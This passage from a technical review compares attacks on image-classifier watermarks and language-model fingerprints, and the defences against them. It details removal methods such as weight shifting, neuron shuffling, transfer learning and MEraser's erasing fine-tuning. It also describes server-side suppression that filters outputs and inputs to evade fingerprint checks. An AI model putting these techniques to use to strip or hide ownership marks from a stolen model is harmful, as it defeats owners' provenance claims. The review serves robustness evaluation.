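| Abstract images | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 54% |
| Abstract images | GTSRB | 51% | 83% |
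| Overlaid content | GTSRB | 0.36% | 53.96% |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that knowing the scheme helps. Fine-tuning had hardly affected Zhang and colleagues' noise and unrelated-picture triggers. Each scheme gives all its triggers the same label, and Lee and colleagues think this consistency lets the model learn a general rule that is harder to disturb. They also found that trigger images from these two schemes had to be changed more than those from the two weakest schemes before the model gave them another label. The same consistency probably makes the two schemes easier to attack for someone who knows about it. The autoencoder's imitations of the noise triggers looked much like the real ones.

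Over all 55 models the advantage was much smaller. Lee and colleagues counted a removal as successful if the model lost at most five points of test accuracy and its watermark accuracy fell below the share of triggers that the owner must match. Without knowledge of the scheme, the thief succeeded on 19 models if the owner must match 10% of the triggers, and on 36 if the owner must match 80%. Counting their detailed results in the same way for the adaptive thief gives 20 and 39:

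| Triggers the owner must match | Scheme unknown | Scheme known | Better of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 20 | 24 |
| 80% | 36 | 39 | 42 |

The last column shows what a thief could achieve by always picking the attack that worked better on each model. A real thief can't tell which attack that is, so these results are an upper bound.

At the 80% level, adaptive fine-tuning succeeded five more times than blind fine-tuning against the noise and unrelated-picture schemes, but two fewer times against the other nine schemes combined. Lee and colleagues write that their adaptive attacks break all 11 schemes, and adaptive fine-tuning did defeat each scheme on at least two of the five collections. But blind fine-tuning did the same for every scheme except the one with unrelated pictures.

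The other adaptive attacks gave similar results. When the thief trained a new model on the stolen model's answers, knowing the scheme raised the number of successes from 16 to 18 at the 10% level. When the thief deleted the neurons that reacted most to the imitated triggers, five models lost marks that had survived deleting the smallest parameters, but a few others kept marks that the simpler deletion had removed. Pruning remained the weaker method in both versions.

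The blind attack in this experiment was also fairly gentle, with a learning rate of 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Chen and colleagues' method used no knowledge of the scheme, yet at its highest learning rate it did about as well as the adaptive thief against both kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the two thieves had different data and attacked different marked models, and the harsher learning rate lowered test accuracy by nearly three points. Still, the adaptive thief's advantage in the first two rows may come partly from being compared with a weak blind attack. Lee and colleagues themselves recommend testing against stronger fine-tuning methods such as Chen and colleagues'.

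### When knowledge made removal worse

On the GTSRB model with overlaid content, 0.36% of the triggers still worked after plain fine-tuning, compared with 53.96% after the adaptive attack. Lee and colleagues traced the adaptive attack's worse result to its autoencoder, which imitated the overlaid content poorly. A specific piece of content, such as a word in a particular place, is harder to imitate than random noise.

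This explains why an attack might add nothing, but not quite why it would do harm. One guess is that the bad imitations took up part of a short training run, competing in each batch with the ordinary photographs, which had removed the mark on their own. The imitations would also teach the model to change its answers for pictures that have little to do with the real triggers. Chance may also play a part, since these are individual runs.

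The adaptive attack failed for a different reason on the GTSRB model with unrelated pictures as triggers, leaving 99.77% of them working. When the researchers left out the additional pictures that the stolen model had labelled, watermark accuracy fell to 0% with no loss of test accuracy. Those pictures came from CIFAR-100 and, like the triggers, had nothing to do with traffic signs. The stolen model may have given some of them the owner's secret label, in which case training on them would have taught the watermark back to the model. Lu and colleagues suggested something similar about abstract triggers.

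Lee and colleagues rightly conclude that this scheme is vulnerable too, because the thief can leave the pictures out. But the thief would have no way of knowing that this was necessary, because test accuracy was fine in both runs and only someone with the trigger set could have distinguished them.

### Turning the scheme's arithmetic against it

Knowing the scheme made a much clearer difference against Uchida and colleagues' weight watermark, which had survived every attack except overwriting in the early tests. Lukas and colleagues designed an attack on it called weight shifting.

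The owner reads each bit from the sign of a sum over the average filter of one layer. If a thief reversed the sign of every filter in that layer, every sum would change sign and every bit would be wrong. The thief wouldn't need the key, because this works for any key. It would also ruin the model, so weight shifting does something milder. It changes every filter W_i to

W_i − λ₁ · W̄ − λ₂ · A

where W̄ is the average filter, A is random noise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength. Averaging over all the filters shows what this does to the message. Apart from the noise, the new average is

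(1 − λ₁) · W̄

If λ₁ is 1, the average filter becomes zero and the owner reads only noise. If λ₁ is greater than 1, the average changes sign and the bits flip. Each individual filter changes much less, as long as the average is small compared with the filters, which is likely when a layer has many different filters. The thief doesn't need to know which layer holds the mark, because the attack treats every convolutional layer this way. Some fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy, using pictures of the right kind but no labels.

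Of the attacks in the study that modify the stolen model, only weight shifting removed this watermark from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same data did not. A thief could also avoid the mark by training a new model on the stolen model's answers, because the new model has different parameters, but that takes much more computing time.

In earlier work, Wang and Kerschbaum found that overwriting easily removes the same watermark, but it failed in Lukas and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ a good deal. Wang and Kerschbaum gave their thief the owner's complete training set and the location of the mark, and had the thief write a new message in every pass over the data. The width of the marked layer may also explain some of the disagreement, since overwriting did far more damage in a narrow layer than in a wide one in Uchida and colleagues' own test.

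Overwriting also depends on the thief choosing the right scheme. When Wang and Kerschbaum tried to overwrite one kind of weight watermark with another, it didn't work for any combination they tested.

DeepSigns writes its message into the activations of a hidden layer, and a thief who knows this can defeat it by shuffling that layer's neurons. The shuffle doesn't change any of the model's answers, provided that the connections to the next layer move with the neurons. But the owner reads the activations in a fixed order, so the message comes out garbled. The attack needs no data and almost no time. It affected none of the other schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested. Uchida and colleagues had avoided the problem by averaging over the filters.

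### Why the method can't be the secret

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023) plays down the known attacks on Uchida and colleagues' scheme on the grounds that they require prior knowledge of the algorithm and suitable data, "both of which are usually impractical". If that were right, an owner could protect a weak scheme by keeping it secret.

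Cryptographers have argued against relying on a secret method since the nineteenth century. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy obtains the system, as long as the key stays secret. Adi and colleagues applied the same standard to watermarks, counting a mark as unremovable only if it withstands someone who knows that it exists and how the owner embeds it.

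There are practical reasons for the rule too. Lee and colleagues point out that an insider can leak the algorithm, and an insider is also a likely source of the stolen model. An owner who uses the mark in a dispute has to explain to a judge how it works, after which the method is no longer secret. Zhang and colleagues' scheme is already public, because IBM patented it and a patent has to describe the invention.

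A leaked method is more serious than a leaked key because it exposes every model the owner has ever marked with it, including copies a thief already has. A leaked key exposes the models that carry it, but the owner can use a different key for the next model. Leaked keys are also a problem for fingerprints in language models.

Secrecy does make an attack harder for a while. A thief who doesn't know the scheme has to guess, and a wrong guess can needlessly reduce accuracy or, as on the GTSRB models, make the result worse. But some guesses have no downside. For that reason alone, Lukas and colleagues shuffled the neurons before every attack in one group of their tests, and any thief who has read their paper can do the same without knowing whether the owner used DeepSigns.

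### Whether the scheme or the data matters more

For trigger sets, a lack of data is usually a greater obstacle than a lack of knowledge about the watermark. Lee and colleagues' adaptive thief failed on 16 of the 55 models at the 80% level. In 12 of these, watermark accuracy fell below 80%, but the model lost more than five points of test accuracy. Nine of the 12 were CIFAR-100 models, for which half of the test set provides only 50 photographs per category. Knowing how the owner made the triggers doesn't help a thief restore accuracy on the ordinary task, but more photographs would. When Chen and colleagues gave their thief four times as many labelled CIFAR-100 photographs, plain fine-tuning caused almost none of its earlier loss in accuracy.

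Noise and unrelated-picture triggers are a partial exception, since a thief who knew the scheme removed them from CIFAR-10 models where the same thief failed without that knowledge. But a thief with more data could probably have used a higher learning rate instead of relying on knowledge of the scheme.

For weight watermarks, by contrast, knowing the scheme matters more than having data. A thief who didn't know Uchida and colleagues' scheme and fine-tuned with a third of the training data left the message readable, while a thief who knew the scheme could remove it with the same data. Against DeepSigns, knowing the scheme was enough without any data. RIGA resisted a thief who knew everything except the secret network that reads the message, but only in its designers' own tests.

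An owner who uses a trigger set therefore faces a tradeoff in choosing labels. Lee and colleagues recommend giving all triggers the same label, because such marks held up best against fine-tuning by a thief who didn't know the scheme. But Wang and colleagues' search looks for a shared label, and a shared label also raises the score of models that weren't stolen, as the 52% threshold for unrelated pictures shows. Random labels avoid both problems, but in most of these experiments they made marks easier to remove by fine-tuning alone.

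## Large comparisons and watermarks built to last

Each team tested its attack with its own choice of networks, data and thresholds, so the results are hard to compare. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven watermarking schemes against 29 attacks under one set of rules, and none of the schemes proved robust. Other researchers have tried to build watermarks that a thief can't remove by training without also harming the model's performance on its main task.

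### The same test for eleven schemes

Seven of the schemes use trigger sets: Adi and colleagues' abstract images, Zhang and colleagues' three kinds of trigger, entangled watermarks, and two schemes, Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks, whose triggers are photographs with small changes computed to fool a classifier. Uchida and colleagues' scheme, DeepMarks and DeepSigns write the mark into the parameters or activations. DAWN puts the mark into the answers of a running service by returning a wrong label for 1% or 2% of queries and keeping a record of them, so a model trained on the service's answers learns the errors too.

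Seven of the 29 attacks alter the pictures before the model receives them, for instance by blurring or compressing them. Fifteen change the stolen model, including four kinds of fine-tuning, and seven train another model on its answers.

Lukas and colleagues watermarked a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (94.20% test accuracy) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (75.48%). For attacks that change the model, the owner trained on two thirds of the training set and the thief had the rest, about 17,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 430,000 for ImageNet. Extraction attacks need more data, so for those the thief had the whole training set without its labels. An attack again counted as successful if the watermark fell below the detection threshold and the model lost at most five percentage points of accuracy.

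A scheme can fail a test simply because the researchers embedded it badly, and an attack can fail because they ran it badly. To limit this, the team tried several settings for both sides, such as the strength of the embedding and the learning rate of the attack. They ran the combinations and entered a payoff for each in a table:

payoff = test accuracy of the cleaned model if the attack succeeded, otherwise 0

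The owner picks the setting that makes the thief's best payoff lowest, and the thief picks the attack setting that earns this payoff. Suppose the owner can embed a mark weakly or strongly, and the best successful attack leaves a 93% accurate model in the weak case and a 90% accurate one in the strong case. The owner then embeds strongly, and the thief ends up with a 90% accurate model. Lukas and colleagues call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side wants to change alone. In their calculation, the thief in effect chooses last and knows the owner's settings, which is reasonable for a worst case.

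This design is good at showing that a scheme fails. If at least one attack can defeat each setting available to the owner, the scheme isn't safe against a thief who has the data described above, knows the network's design and has unlimited computing power. The results are an upper limit on each scheme's robustness against such a thief, because better attacks would do at least as well.

We learn less from this design about what a real thief would achieve, because the researchers used the secret keys to calculate the payoffs. A thief with twenty cleaned copies, all about 93% accurate, can't tell which still carry the mark. The safest choice is the copy from the harshest attack, which probably loses more accuracy than the study reports. The published losses are the smallest with which a thief could remove the mark using these attacks.

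### No scheme survived, and no single attack was enough

On CIFAR-10, the thief lost less than one point of test accuracy whichever scheme the owner used. On ImageNet, the loss was three points for entangled watermarks and at most two for the others. Attacks that change the stolen model were enough to remove every mark on CIFAR-10 and every mark except the entangled one on ImageNet, but different schemes required different attacks. Removing Uchida and colleagues' mark, for example, required weight shifting. Shafieinejad and colleagues' attack, which shrinks the parameters hard and then fine-tunes, removed five of the eleven marks on CIFAR-10 and only two on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues conclude that robustness on one dataset doesn't imply robustness on another. They generally found marks harder to remove on ImageNet, which they attribute to the more complex task and to the greater damage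 that attacks do to models trained on it.

The most effective attack was transfer learning. The thief downloads a public model trained for another purpose, replaces its output layer, and fine-tunes it on pictures labelled by the stolen model. The researchers used a network that Google published in 2017, trained on the photo collection Open Images, and fine-tuned it for five passes. This is still fine-tuning, but it starts from a model that never carried the watermark rather than from the stolen copy. The public model already has filters for edges and textures and has little need to relearn them, so a watermark that depends on the stolen model's own low-level filters may not carry over.

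Transfer learning failed to remove the watermarks of two schemes on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' noise triggers and Blackmarks. Lukas and colleagues write that it removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results list DAWN as an exception. The only attack that defeated DAWN on CIFAR-10 was designed for it. That attack queries the service with several cropped or flipped versions of each picture and averages the answers, which removes most of the planted errors.

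When the team combined transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the model to give less confident answers, all eleven watermarks disappeared on both datasets. If one method works against every known scheme, a thief who can't check the result can use it without knowing which scheme the owner chose, and still have some reason to expect success. That reason is weaker for schemes that came out after the method, and the researchers still needed the secret keys to find out that the method worked.

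Zhang and colleagues' unrelated pictures and the entangled watermarks took the most computing time to remove on both datasets, while the abstract images took almost none on CIFAR-10.

### Entangled watermarks

A mark might last longer if ordinary pictures kept reminding the model of it. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, use a tiny example to show why ordinary marks lack this property. Their model receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if the sum exceeds 1. As a watermark, it should also answer "yes" whenever the second number is −1. One small network does both:

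score = R(x₁) + 2 · R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

Here R(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and a positive score means "yes". For ordinary inputs the formula reduces to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is correct. For x₂ = −1 it reduces to x₁, which is positive, so the mark works. The researchers then trained a copy on this network's answers to ordinary inputs, and it learned

score = 0.96 · R(x₁) + 1.08 · R(x₂) − 1

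The copy is nearly as good on ordinary inputs, but at x₂ = −1 its score is at most −0.04, so it answers "no" and the mark is gone. In the original network, R(x₂ + 2) carried the mark and also helped with the ordinary task. Sharing parameters in this way was not enough to preserve the mark, because the ordinary inputs gave no information about the intended answer at x₂ = −1.

To supply such a hint, Jia and colleagues train the network to describe trigger images internally in the same way as ordinary pictures. The owner takes pictures from one category, adds a small pattern such as a white square, and gives them the label of another category. Normally the network puts these triggers in a cluster of their own, far from the ordinary members of the category whose label they carry. The owner measures this separation with a quantity called the soft nearest neighbour loss:

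S = − average of log (closeness to own group / closeness to everything)

The two groups are the triggers and the ordinary pictures of the target category. The closeness of two pictures is e^(−d²/T), where d is the distance between the network's internal descriptions of them and T sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. S is low when the groups sit apart and high when they mix. On the batches that contain triggers, the owner trains on

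total loss = E₀ − κ · (S summed over the layers)

where E₀ is the ordinary loss and κ sets how much mixing counts. Because of the minus sign, the network lowers its loss by mixing the groups. A thief who wants it to stop treating the triggers as members of that category should then also damage its recognition of the real members.

The designers mainly tested extraction. They trained new models on the marked models' answers and measured how much more often each copy matched the triggers than an unmarked model would. The difference averaged 38 percentage points over six tests, compared with 6 for an ordinary trigger set. On CIFAR-10 it was 19, compared with 8. Marking lowered test accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but by about three on one larger network. The CIFAR-10 mark was weak even before extraction, when the marked model matched triggers only 26 points more often than an unmarked one.

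Jia and colleagues also ran two kinds of fine-tuning on extracted copies. One was fine-pruning, which deletes neurons and then trains the rest. When accuracy began to suffer, half of the neurons were gone and about 20% of the triggers still worked. However, the marked model had labelled the training pictures, and the researchers point out that such labels contain information about the mark. A thief whose pictures were labelled independently would avoid this problem, so the test somewhat favours the owner.

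The other test adapted a traffic-sign classifier to a second collection of signs. Fine-tuning only the last layers did not affect the mark. When the researchers fine-tuned all the layers, the model reached 98.56% on the new signs, and the mark began to weaken as they raised the learning rate. They report that the mark outlasted what the model had learned earlier.

A thief who knows the scheme can try to separate the two groups again by training with the sign of κ reversed, but has to guess which pair of categories the owner used. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, the mark fell from 49% to 23% after a wrong guess and to 6% after a right one. Ten categories allow 90 pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that trying them all takes too much effort to be worthwhile. But when Lukas and colleagues built the scheme, they chose the two categories that the model treated as most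 similar, and a thief who knows that rule could probably narrow the list a lot. Similar categories also raise the decision threshold, because innocent models confuse them too. That may be why the threshold was 16% on ImageNet, where the pair was tiger shark and hammerhead, and 5% on CIFAR-10, where it was deer and frog.

Tests by other teams have been mixed. In Lukas and colleagues' comparison, entangled watermarks were the hardest to remove on ImageNet, where no attack that changed the stolen model removed them. They also withstood training from scratch on the model's answers on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Transfer learning removed them on both datasets, and Shafieinejad and colleagues' attack removed them on CIFAR-10. The comparison also found that embedding sometimes made the model forget an entire category, which is easy to miss on ImageNet because it lowers test accuracy by only about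 0.1 points. Ngo and colleagues found no consistent advantage for entanglement. Overall, the method seems to make removal harder on a large task, but it also makes training more delicate.

### Training against nearby unmarked models

Gan and colleagues found that many unmarked models lie close to a marked one, and they designed a defence around this. At every training step, the owner looks for a nearby model that has lost the mark and adjusts the parameters so that it would have kept it:

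minimise: loss on photographs + α · (largest loss on triggers within distance ε)

Finding the true largest loss is infeasible, so the method takes one step of length ε in the direction that raises the trigger loss fastest. On CIFAR-10, ε was 2% of the length of the parameter vector and α was 0.01. In the earlier experiment, a short run of fine-tuning moved the parameters farther, by 14%, but not in the worst direction.

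The idea failed at first. After fine-tuning, 58% of the overlaid-text triggers still worked, compared with 57% for ordinary marking. The researchers traced this to batch normalisation, which during training rescales data using the average and spread of the current batch. The owner had strengthened the mark on batches of triggers, but a thief fine-tunes on batches of ordinary photographs, which have different averages. When the researchers rescaled the triggers with averages from ordinary photographs, 97% of the triggers still worked after fine-tuning.

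The fine-tuning in these tests was harsh by the standards of watermark designers' own evaluations. The thief had 20% of the data, a portion the owner hadn't used, and trained for 30 passes with a learning rate that began at 0.05 and halved every five passes. The table shows the watermark accuracy that remained, and its last column shows how much more test accuracy the owner lost than with ordinary marking. The ImageNet subset has 100 categories and 50,000 training pictures.

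| Dataset | Trigger images | Ordinary marking | With the defence | Cost to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Overlaid text | 57% | 97% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 28% | 67% | 0.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated pictures | 19% | 96% | 0.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Overlaid text | 20% | 97% | 0.4 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 61% | 85% | 1.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Unrelated pictures | 7% | 97% | 1.5 points |
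| ImageNet subset | Overlaid text | 22% | 58% | 2.5 points |
| ImageNet subset | Noise | 10% | 34% | 3.0 points |
| ImageNet subset | Unrelated pictures | 47% | 94% | 1.1 points |

The thief's models lost between 1.7 and 4.6 points of test accuracy in attacks on the defended marks, which is within the five-point limit. Unrelated pictures held up best as triggers, as they often do in these experiments. Noise triggers were the weakest, and Aiken and colleagues' laundering attack, which rebuilds the trigger and then unlearns it, left 3% or less of the noise mark on all three datasets. The defence was also weaker on a smaller network, MobileNetV2, where 68% of the overlaid-text triggers survived fine-tuning, perhaps because a small network has less spare capacity for a mark.

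Gan and colleagues also retested ROSE, a 2022 scheme whose designers had reported a watermark accuracy of 92.5% after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001. In the retest, ROSE scored 97.5% at that rate, 77.5% at 0.001 and 10% at 0.02, while the defended watermark scored 99% at 0.02. ROSE's designers had presented a test at a tiny learning rate as evidence of robustness years after Chen and colleagues had shown why such tests are not good evidence.

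The defence did worse in Ngo and colleagues' comparison, where it led on the vision transformer but not on ResNet-18, the network Gan and colleagues mainly used. Ngo and colleagues used a different optimiser, more data and longer training, and it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

A bigger omission is extraction, which Gan and colleagues didn't test because, they said, it usually needs too many training samples. Yet the attacker in their own CIFAR-10 tests had 10,000 photographs, and according to Lukas and colleagues, extraction by transfer learning needs only about 5,000 unlabelled ones there. The defence protects a region around the marked model's parameters, and an attacker who starts from a different model never enters that region.

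### Triggers made from the ordinary task

An owner can make triggers out of ordinary pictures instead of forcing a foreign trigger to resemble them. AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key*, cut each photograph into small blocks and use a secret string of bits to choose which colour values to invert in every block. They train the classifier on both the plain and the altered photographs, with the true label for each. To check a suspect classifier, the owner counts how often it assigns the same label to a photograph and its altered version. With 2 × 2 blocks, the labels matched for 96% of photographs in the marked classifier and 11% in an unmarked one. Any photograph can serve as a trigger, so there is no separate trigger set for a thief to discover.

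They then acted as a thief trying to add a rival key by fine-tuning, at learning rates of up to 0.2. With 100 photographs, the owner's mark fell from 96% to 94% and test accuracy from 92.7% to 89.4%. With 5,000 photographs, the mark fell to 87% and accuracy to 86.4%, a loss of accuracy beyond the five-point limit. The thief's own key then scored 84%, so a judge would have seen two claims of almost equal strength. The mark and the ordinary accuracy declined together, as the designers intended. But the experiment doesn't show what happens when the thief has enough photographs to restore the accuracy, which Chen and colleagues' results suggest is the dangerous case.

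*DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes each trigger a collage of four shrunken ordinary pictures, one from each of four categories. To choose the categories, the owner averages the internal descriptions of the pictures in each category, sorts these averages into four clusters, and picks the category nearest the centre of each. On CIFAR-10 this gave airplane, cat, horse and truck. Each trigger's label is the category an unmarked model finds least likely, in this case frog. During training, an extra loss pulls the triggers towards the ordinary frogs and pushes different categories apart. The owner then trains a practice copy on the marked model's answers and keeps 2,000 triggers that work on both the marked model and the copy but fail on an unmarked model.

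The collages share features with pictures that any thief would use, which seems to help the watermark survive extraction. When Yang and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 model using a different picture collection, the copy still matched 99% of the triggers. The shared features also help prevent false accusations, since none of the unmarked models they tested matched more than 8% of the triggers, well under the 20% threshold. For comparison, they reran entangled watermarks, which did poorly on CIFAR-10. Even the marked model matched only 19% of its triggers, and it had lost four points of accuracy.

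For fine-tuning, they repeated the four methods that Adi and colleagues had used. The lowest score was 56.7%, on CIFAR-100, after they had randomised the output layer and retrained the whole model. They specify which layers change but not the learning rate, so it's hard to know how aggressive the fine-tuning was. An adaptive thief did more damage by fine-tuning an extracted CIFAR-10 copy on collages with random labels. The watermark score settled above 40% when the thief used random categories, and at 27% when the thief knew the correct four. Even 27% is good evidence of copying, because innocent models rarely match. A thief is also unlikely to know all four categories, because applying the owner's selection rule to the copy with real CIFAR-10 data identified only two.

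Yang and colleagues report that the mark also survives transfer learning, with at least 70% of triggers working after 100 passes. But the models learned their new tasks poorly, and a mark can more easily survive training that hardly changes the model's behaviour. One model adapted from clothing to handwritten digits scored between 70% and 87%, depending on the method, while the small network that Jia and colleagues trained on the same digits scored 99%. The models adapted from CIFAR-100 to a hundred ImageNet categories averaged under 9%.

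These experiments also tested a different attack from the one of the same name that did so well in Lukas and colleagues' comparison. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the marked model for a new task, whereas the earlier attack fine-tuned a public, unmarked model on the stolen model's answers. Yang and colleagues don't report trying the earlier attack. DeepTracer might well survive it, since its triggers are designed to pass through a model's answers. So far, though, the evidence for its robustness comes from its own designers, who used CIFAR-10 models that were about 85% accurate, while Lukas and colleagues used one that was 94% accurate.

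## Fine-tuning against ownership fingerprints in language models

Language models write text instead of choosing among categories, but owners usually mark them with a kind of trigger set too. Researchers call these marks fingerprints, though most of them are the trigger-set watermarks of 2018, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEraser*.

### A secret question with a preset answer

Suppose a company releases a language model under a licence that forbids commercial use. Before the release, it invents ten questions that nobody would ask, such as "What does the lighthouse keeper of Orrin Bay feed his tortoise?", and picks a random word as the answer to each, such as "marzipan" for this one. It fine-tunes the model on the ten pairs, mixed with ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't answer "marzipan" to every question about tortoises. If a suspicious chatbot appears later,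 the company asks it the ten questions and counts how many of the preset answers it gives.

If the company drew each word from a list of 1,000, an innocent chatbot has a one in 1,000 chance of matching on any one question. The chance that it matches on at least two is

P ≈ C(10, 2) · 0.001² ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000. An image classifier with ten categories has to match about a quarter of a 100-image trigger set to give evidence that strong. A thief therefore has to destroy nearly every fingerprint, and a scheme that loses half of its fingerprints may still work perfectly well in a dispute. As with image triggers, the calculation fails if all the prompts share one reply.

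Instructional Fingerprinting, published by Xu, Wang and colleagues in 2024, became the baseline for later work. Each of its prompts asks the model to decrypt a strange message, with a hint that this is a fingerprint, and the model replies with a fixed sentence containing the "decryption". To prevent false alarms, the owner also trains the model to apologise when the message is just a random string. Chain & Hash, from the same year, uses unusual but natural questions, each answered with a random word. A cryptographic procedure picks the words so that nobody can invent a fingerprint afterwards.

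### When the user only wants a better model

A licensed user who fine-tunes a downloaded model on medical questions isn't trying to remove its fingerprint, but papers often call this kind of fine-tuning an attack. *KinGuard* (2026) and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) both use the term for fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data that doesn't target the fingerprint.

The results vary widely between schemes. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned four models on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. *MEraser* used 300 or 6,000 ordinary conversations. *Construction-Driven Injection* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned newer models on Alpaca and a collection of mathematics problems. The table gives the share of fingerprints that worked before and after fine-tuning.

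| Fingerprint | Model | Fine-tuned on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Llama-2-7B and three others | Alpaca | – | 100% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Llama-2-7B | 6,000 conversations | 100% | 100% |
| UTF (prompts made of rare tokens) | Llama-2-7B | 300 conversations | 100% | 75% |
| UTF | Llama-2-7B | 6,000 conversations | 100% | 3% |
| Chain & Hash | Llama-2-7B | 300 conversations | 100% | 0% |
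| FPEdit (written in by editing parameters) | Qwen3.5-9B | Alpaca | 95% | 78% |
| Cui and colleagues' scheme | Qwen3.5-9B | Alpaca | 99.6% | 88% |
| Cui and colleagues' scheme | Qwen3.5-9B | Mathematics | 99.6% | 94% |
| Cui and colleagues' scheme | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Alpaca | 93% | 55% |

Even 55% would be enough in a dispute, since Cui and colleagues use 132 fingerprints, each with its own reply. Chain & Hash clearly fails, and *KinGuard* also reports that ordinary fine-tuning erased it completely. *KinGuard* calls Instructional Fingerprinting unreliable too, but two other teams measured 100%. *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports nearly perfect survival for its own fingerprints after fine-tuning on Alpaca and on a set of medical conversations.

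The MEraser paper attributes the difference to how prompts map to replies. In its account, Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF teach the model to give many prompts the same reply, and training spreads that association widely through the model. Chain & Hash ties each prompt to its own word through a narrow link that is easily overwritten. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that, in image classifiers, trigger sets with a single shared label held up best against fine-tuning.

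Cui and colleagues tried to place the fingerprint where ordinary training seldom reaches, using prompts that mix words from languages that are rare in training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Alpaca and measured the gradient that reached the model's entry for each word. Words in English fingerprints received about 24 times as much gradient as the mixed-language words. This is the situation described earlier, in which the gradient doesn't act on the mark. However, the measurement covers only the word entries, and in Shekhar and colleagues' experiment a mark faded because other layers changed. Cui and colleagues don't claim that the measurement proves their hypothesis.

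For fingerprints trained in by LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged, the paper lists the same seven figures for Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B. Two different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal place on all seven, so this comparison probably contains an error.

Learning rate matters here, as it did for image classifiers. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) handles this better than most papers, fine-tuning at the highest rate that kept training stable. However, its simulated thief does not try to find or disturb the fingerprint.

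### Fine-tuning to erase

MEraser relies on a fingerprint being a memorised pairing of prompt and reply. It fine-tunes the stolen model in two phases. The first uses conversations whose replies don't fit their prompts, which weakens memorised pairings in general. The second uses ordinary conversations to repair the model. The thief doesn't need to know any of the secret prompts or replies.

Using 300 examples in the first phase and 600 in the second, the method removed all Instructional Fingerprinting, UTF and Chain & Hash fingerprints from the three 7-billion-parameter models tested. Fine-tuning on 300 ordinary conversations had left all of the Instructional Fingerprinting fingerprints and three quarters of the UTF fingerprints in place, so the content of the examples seems to matter more than their number. Most of the effect also transferred between fingerprinted copies of the same base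 model without new training, although 37.5% of one scheme's fingerprints survived.

The harm to the model depended on the scheme. The team measured it by perplexity, which describes how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

| Model | Fingerprint | Perplexity, marked | After erasing | After repair |
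|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Instructional Fingerprinting | 4.80 | 17.33 | 7.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | UTF | 9.31 | 5.35 | 4.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | Chain & Hash | 6.71 | 5.53 | 4.65 |
| Mistral-7B | Instructional Fingerprinting | 4.09 | 15.85 | 6.87 |
| AmberChat-7B | Instructional Fingerprinting | 4.26 | 25.2 | 9.10 |

For UTF and Chain & Hash, the cleaned Llama model predicted text better than the fingerprinted one, probably because adding the fingerprints had damaged it. Removing Instructional Fingerprinting left perplexity 1.5 to 2.1 times as high as before. Scores on question-answering tests fell only slightly, but these three perplexity results are hard to reconcile with the team's description of the cleaned models as close to the originals. A second table in the same paper gives a perplexity of 4.72 instead of 7.31 for what appears to be the same cleaned Llama model.

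Instructional Fingerprinting also took harsher settings to remove than the other two schemes. A thief who can't see whether the fingerprint is gone wouldn't know to use them. Guo and colleagues raised the same objection to Chen and colleagues' method for image classifiers. The obvious answer is to always use the harsh settings and accept the loss in quality.

No removal method was best against every fingerprint. Merging the marked Llama model with another model by averaging their parameters removed Instructional Fingerprinting and UTF but left 60% to 80% of the Chain & Hash fingerprints, which fine-tuning on 300 ordinary conversations had removed.

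### Hiding the fingerprint instead of removing it

A thief who sells access to a stolen model controls everything between the customer and the model, so the thief may not need to remove the fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) got past the checks of ten schemes this way, without fine-tuning the model or otherwise changing its parameters. Boenisch's review calls this kind of attack suppression.

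The researchers gave the thief the full description of each scheme but none of its secret prompts or replies, and tailored the attack to the scheme's weakness. Six schemes rely on a memorised reply, to which a marked model gives an unusually high probability. The thief's server can detect this and block the reply. Three others use gibberish-like prompts produced by a computer search, so the server refuses to answer text to which a small language model assigns a very low probability. The tenth, the domain-specific watermark, makes certain words more likely when the model writes about one subject, such as health. The attack estimates which words these are and makes them less likely.

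| Weakness | Schemes | What the thief interferes with | Checks evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised reply | Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash, Perinucleus, Implicit Fingerprints, FPEdit | Output | 100% |
| Memorised reply | EditMF | Output | 94% |
| Unnatural prompt | ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | Input | 100% |
| Statistical pattern | Domain-specific watermark | Output | 65% |

The attacks on Instructional Fingerprinting lowered average scores on four standard tests by less than 5%. Some of the 100% evasion rates hold only if the owner requires the reply to begin with the preset words. When the owner accepted the words anywhere in the reply, the thief evaded 95% of the Chain & Hash checks and about 90% of the FPEdit checks, and the model lost up to about 10% of its usefulness.

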